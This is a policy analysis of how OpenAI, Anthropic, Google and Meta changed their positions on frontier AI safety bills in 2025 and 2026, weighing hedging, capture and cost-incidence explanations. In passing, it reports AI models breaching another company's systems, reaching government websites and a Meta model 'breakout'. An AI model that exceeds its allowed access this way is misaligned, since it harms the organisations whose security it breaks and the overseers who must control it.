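Chris Lehane's letter to Newsom in August 2025 makes OpenAI's opposition to SB 53 harder to explain. The letter never mentions the bill, although legislators were considering it at the time. Lehane wrote that the European Union's code of practice, which OpenAI intended to sign, "already creates requirements similar to many being contemplated in California". If so, SB 53 would have added little to OpenAI's workload.

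OpenAI may have disliked the precedent SB 53 would set. Lehane warned Newsom against creating an AI version of the California Environmental Quality Act, a state law that builders blame for years of delay. In a post the next day, OpenAI mentioned 1,000 bills moving through state legislatures. This is the precipitation risk that Drahos's oil executives worried about, and the audits in Illinois later showed that OpenAI's worry was reasonable. For OpenAI, the expensive part of SB 53 was whatever other states might build on it, which a narrow count of compliance costs leaves out.

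Anthropic endorsed SB 53. Meta, which had fought SB 1047, called SB 53 a step in the right direction after the legislature had passed it and sent it to the governor. The hedging theory predicts this kind of late, lukewarm endorsement.

New York's RAISE Act drew more opposition than SB 53, although the version eventually enacted closely resembles it. Trade groups that represent Google, Meta and Amazon opposed the bill. Jack Clark, who leads Anthropic's policy work, also opposed it, though more mildly, and criticised it in public. Anthropic evidently doesn't support every frontier rule. That counts against the idea that it simply wants its rivals regulated, since rules in a second large state would have served that purpose equally well.

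### OpenAI changed course before the summer

OpenAI's change of position appears to have begun by May 2026, before the July incidents in which its models breached another company's systems. In April it was backing SB 3444, the Illinois liability shield. By May it had disowned the shield and endorsed another Illinois bill, SB 315, which included annual audits. In June it published a blueprint for federal frontier rules. Most accounts of the change start in August, after the incidents.

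SB 315 also resembles the General Motors case on fuel economy, in which the politics changed but the cost of complying did not. OpenAI accepted the audits, a new cost, after California and New York had enacted frontier laws, which is good evidence that political pressure influenced its position. The evidence would be stronger if the audits began before 2028, because a young company in a fast-moving market may give little weight to a cost that far away.

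OpenAI seems willing to accept audits only up to a point. Legislators in Massachusetts proposed that large developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months, whereas Illinois requires an audit once a year. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that the proposal put Anthropic at odds with Google and OpenAI. In September, Lehane wrote that OpenAI supported "independent audits" in the Massachusetts legislation, which stops short of endorsing the bill. OpenAI's position looks like hedging, in which a company backs the mildest version of a rule that will satisfy legislators.

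### The requests of August and September

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or under evaluation. It was the first major developer to ask for changes to the law, according to Constantin (2026, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). SB 53 had not required the company to tell anyone when its models hacked Hugging Face in July.

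OpenAI's request was narrow and carried little risk for the company, though it may have been sincere. It wanted developers to monitor for conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise that organisation's confidential information, which closely describes what OpenAI's own models had just done. A duty to report such incidents would have added little burden, because OpenAI had already disclosed this one voluntarily. The request also came ten days before the end of California's legislative session, so legislators had almost no time to act on it that year.

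The announcement of 9 September went further. Lehane called on Congress to pass mandatory national rules before it adjourned, and endorsed four California bills. Newsom signed two of them, SB 813 and AB 1405, that same day (Shah, 2026, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*). He signed SB 1119 the next day in a batch of 13 child-safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The fourth, AB 1864, became law on 30 September (CalMatters, 2026, *AB 1864*).

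| Bill | What it does | Who has the duties | Became law |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Sets up a process for recognising independent assessors of AI risk | Organisations that want recognition | Signed 9 September |
| AB 1405 | Creates a register of AI auditors and rules for their independence | AI auditors | Signed 9 September |
| SB 1119 | Requires age checks, parental controls, crisis protocols and child-safety audits | Companies that run companion chatbots | Signed 10 September |
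| AB 1864 | Requires sellers of synthetic DNA, and of machines that make it, to follow federal screening standards | Those sellers, with fines of up to $5,000 a day | 30 September |

Of the four bills, only SB 1119, a narrow harm law, puts duties on OpenAI. The other three bind assessors, auditors and biotechnology companies. Lehane endorsed all four after they had passed the legislature, and his endorsement was published on the day of the signing, so it can't have done much to get them signed. Cost incidence is the theory that best explains why OpenAI could support these bills.

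SB 1119 carries some real costs, including an outside audit. In its August letter of support, OpenAI listed protections that its product for teenagers already had, such as parental controls and stricter defaults on self-harm. It also wrote that the implementation period would bring opportunities to "improve key provisions". Capture theory predicts that companies will keep working on a law's details after it passes, and OpenAI indicated that it intends to do so. This is not improper, and some of the provisions may well need improving.

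Capture theory fits AB 1405 less well, because a company that hoped for friendly auditors would have no reason to welcome rules that make auditors independent.

Lehane's call for national rules was bolder than the state endorsements but vaguer. He wrote that OpenAI expected to support a federal bill that "materially raises the safety bar", but he did not name one. He could have endorsed the FRONTIER Act, whose text had been public since July. When Kwon asked for federal rules in 2024, he backed bills that imposed no duties. By 2026 OpenAI had moved to asking for duties, but the change was smaller than the headlines suggested because Lehane did not back a bill that would impose them.

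### "Has supported"

In the same post, Lehane wrote that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. This is plainly true of SB 315, but it leaves out that the company lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 and asked Newsom for a way around California's requirements. The claim could be true of SB 53 if it refers to support OpenAI gave after the bill became law, but most readers would think OpenAI had helped to pass it. Lehane did admit that OpenAI had not previously endorsed "some of these bills", but he was referring to the four new ones.

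Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) similarly refers to the company's support for state laws that require safety frameworks and incident reporting, but doesn't name any of them. When companies start to claim they supported a law, it has probably become too popular or too well established to fight. These claims are therefore useful evidence of political pressure in 2026, though poor evidence of what the companies did in 2025.

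### Developers that moved less

Google published its paper in June 2026, before the July incidents. It proposed a new regulator for frontier models, funded by the industry and supervised by a federal agency. The regulator's board would include industry representatives. Before releasing a materially new model, a developer would attest that it had followed its own published safety framework, and auditors would check its compliance once a year.

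The audit terms favor the companies being audited. Auditors would work from a predefined set of documents, the company could fix problems before the report became final, and the regulator would receive the final report in confidence. In *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, Google's president of global affairs, Walker (2026), called the audits "voluntary", which seems inconsistent with the paper's discussion of enforcing binding rules. The proposal is a good example of a company accepting regulation while concentrating on who writes the standards. But Google has a respectable argument for it, since a body with industry money could pay enough to hire people who understand the technology. The supervising agency would also have a veto.

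For everyday uses of AI, Google wanted separate laws against specific harms, with rules on "outputs, not inputs". It asked Congress to require watermarks "like SynthID", its own system. Such a rule would require competitors to do work that Google has already done.

In August 2026, by contrast, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay rejecting government review of models before release. He argued that the United States could lose its lead if a release were delayed "even by a month", and offered to show the government partly trained models instead. The Cato Institute (2026), which favours free markets, praised the contrast between his approach and letting federal officials screen models for up to a month. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the main policy statements of five developers, and only Meta's did not mention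 external audits or tests by outsiders as a condition of release.

According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Zuckerberg also promised that Meta's independent board would approve the company's safety criteria and check releases against them. He announced that Meta would let people download two more models. The board resembles the voluntary restraint in Maxwell and colleagues' model, since Meta is offering its own oversight so that others feel less need to impose theirs. Meta's objection to outside review hasn't changed much since 2024, and neither has the reason such review would burden it more than other companies.

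Pielemeier and colleagues found that Anthropic wanted the most regulation. It proposed a federal agency that could test frontier models and block their release, and it opposed overriding state laws unless the federal law was at least as strict as its own proposal. OpenAI wanted to build up the existing federal testing centre, but did not say whether the centre should be able to block releases. Microsoft's main statement, which proposed licences for powerful models, dates from 2023 and is too old to show the company's current position.

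| Developer | SB 1047 in 2024 | Frontier rules in autumn 2026 | Its models breached or probed outside systems | Preparing to sell shares to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Thought the benefits likely outweighed the costs | An agency that can block a release | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Mandatory federal testing and audits; no position on blocking releases | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Expressed concerns | An industry-funded regulator that checks developers against their own frameworks | Yes | No, already listed |
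| Meta | Expressed concerns | No review before release | Yes | No, already listed |

Anthropic's change since 2024 is easy to miss because the company was fairly friendly to regulation both before and after it. In his letter on SB 1047, Amodei objected to enforcement before any harm had occurred, which he thought too rigid for such a young science. A government power to block a release is about the strongest form of such enforcement. But Amodei also wrote that more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years. He signaled the change before anyone could know how the politics would turn out, and it came on that timeline. This is better evidence of sincere agreement than any single endorsement, although by 2026 Anthropic could also more easily afford to comply with stricter rules.

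### Why OpenAI moved

The July incidents can't fully explain OpenAI's shift. OpenAI had already accepted audits in Illinois before they happened, and other developers had similar trouble without drawing the same conclusion. Constantin reports that Meta disclosed a comparable breakout within days of OpenAI's, yet Zuckerberg's essay that August rejected outside review. The incidents do explain the content of the August request, which matches them too closely to be a coincidence.

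OpenAI's own explanation was the recent jump in AI capabilities. Lehane wrote that AI agents could already do some research tasks that take skilled people several days, and quoted the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had called for "extreme caution". Later events give this explanation some support, because OpenAI made two decisions that cost far more than a blog post. It paused training of its most capable models on 25 September, and three days later it said it would not release its newest one, GPT-6.1 Astra.

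OpenAI's managers also came under heavy pressure. According to Lau and colleagues, OpenAI disclosed in September that its models had reached American and Australian government websites, and *The New York Times* reported that executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight to keep releases on schedule. OpenAI's managers were probably more worried about their models in September than in the spring, but it is less clear that worry alone would have changed their minds. Every developer's models had become more capable, and Meta's managers didn't change their position.

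OpenAI had also been complying with a new state law, California's SB 53, since January 2026. Vormedal and Meckling's theory predicts that this would make the company more supportive of disclosure rules, but adapting to SB 53 gave it no reason to ask for a stricter law.

Shah notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, and Quiroz-Gutierrez suggests that the August request could help OpenAI show investors that it took safety seriously. Investors also dislike unknown legal risks, and a company that has just hacked a stranger's servers faces many of them. In the table above, the two developers with planned offerings asked for stronger rules than the two listed ones did, as Finnegan and Meckling's findings on listed companies would suggest. With only four companies, though, this could easily be chance, and Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 a year earlier.

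The midterm campaign also raised the pressure. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. OpenAI couldn't have known that figure in September, but it had presumably seen earlier polls. State politicians were getting bolder too. On 3 September the sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois laws told developers to agree on a verifiable way to slow down, and added that such an agreement should not replace government action (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). In the week of Lehane's announcement, according to The Next Web, Florida's attorney general proposed criminal sanctions and a power to suspend AI companies from operating in the state.

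A company that backs a law as a hedge does so to avoid a worse alternative, and in Illinois that alternative was hard to identify. By September there was an obvious candidate. OpenAI endorsed California's bills and said nothing about Florida's proposal.

OpenAI could have wanted the rules to put its rivals under the same constraint, a different motive from the one critics usually allege and one that doesn't require OpenAI to have a cost advantage. Lehane wanted the rules to cover "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier and to leave out start-ups nowhere near it. That would bind Google, Meta and Anthropic, which could otherwise gain ground while OpenAI slowed down. A statute that slows everyone also avoids the legal risk of companies agreeing to slow down together. Days after Amodei called for a slower pace and Sam Altman matched his commitment, four subscribers sued Anthropic,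 OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI for allegedly breaking antitrust law.

Perceived pressure predicted the direction of OpenAI's shift better than any other factor. As frontier laws spread, OpenAI went from opposing them to accepting them, starting with the kind already in force. Pressure also predicted the timing of the first step, in May, when two large states had passed laws and a third was about to. It would not have predicted that OpenAI would move again in late August. The July incidents explain that timing, and the theories account for accidents only as a source of more pressure. Pressure also doesn't explain why OpenAI asked California for more than the law required. Explaining that requires sincere concern, an interest in binding rivals, or a belief that a request made ten days before the end of the session carried little risk.

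The cost-incidence theory predicted OpenAI's overall shift poorly. OpenAI fought SB 53 in 2025 even though the bill would have added little to its burden, and it endorsed the audits in SB 315 even though they were a new burden. The theory did correctly predict which state bills the company would single out for praise in September.

### After the accord and the elections

On 29 September the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. It commits the companies to internal controls, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. Trump had dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" earlier that month, and Republican senators had blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that the House speaker promised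 "steady hands" but no legislation on the day of the accord.

Meta signed the accord, agreeing to external audits on terms that no court will enforce, a few weeks after publishing a policy statement that did not mention them. Meta seems to object less to auditors than to a law about them. Preemptive accommodation predicts this sort of bargain, and also that companies will use the accord to argue that legislation is unnecessary. If OpenAI stops asking Congress for mandatory rules now that it has signed a voluntary version, its September request will look much more like an attempt to head off rules it would like less.

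The elections on 3 November made that more likely. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and will control both from January 2027. But Lau and colleagues report that Democrats have not settled how to handle AI. Some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special AI panel because it would take work away from their own committees. Senate Democrats kept Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI. *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation* (Wheatley, 2026) describes one early effort to work across party lines, but Trump can veto any bill that results.

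The states may matter sooner. Democrats took full control of six more state governments and now hold 30 governorships, so developers could face strict bills in more places. These gains have not made audits or pre-release tests cheaper, so if Google and Meta start to endorse binding state rules in 2027, political pressure will be the most likely reason. Meta is the harder case because review before release would still cost it more than the others. If it kept opposing binding rules despite a Congress that favoured them and 30 Democratic governors, that would be good evidence that cost can outweigh pressure.
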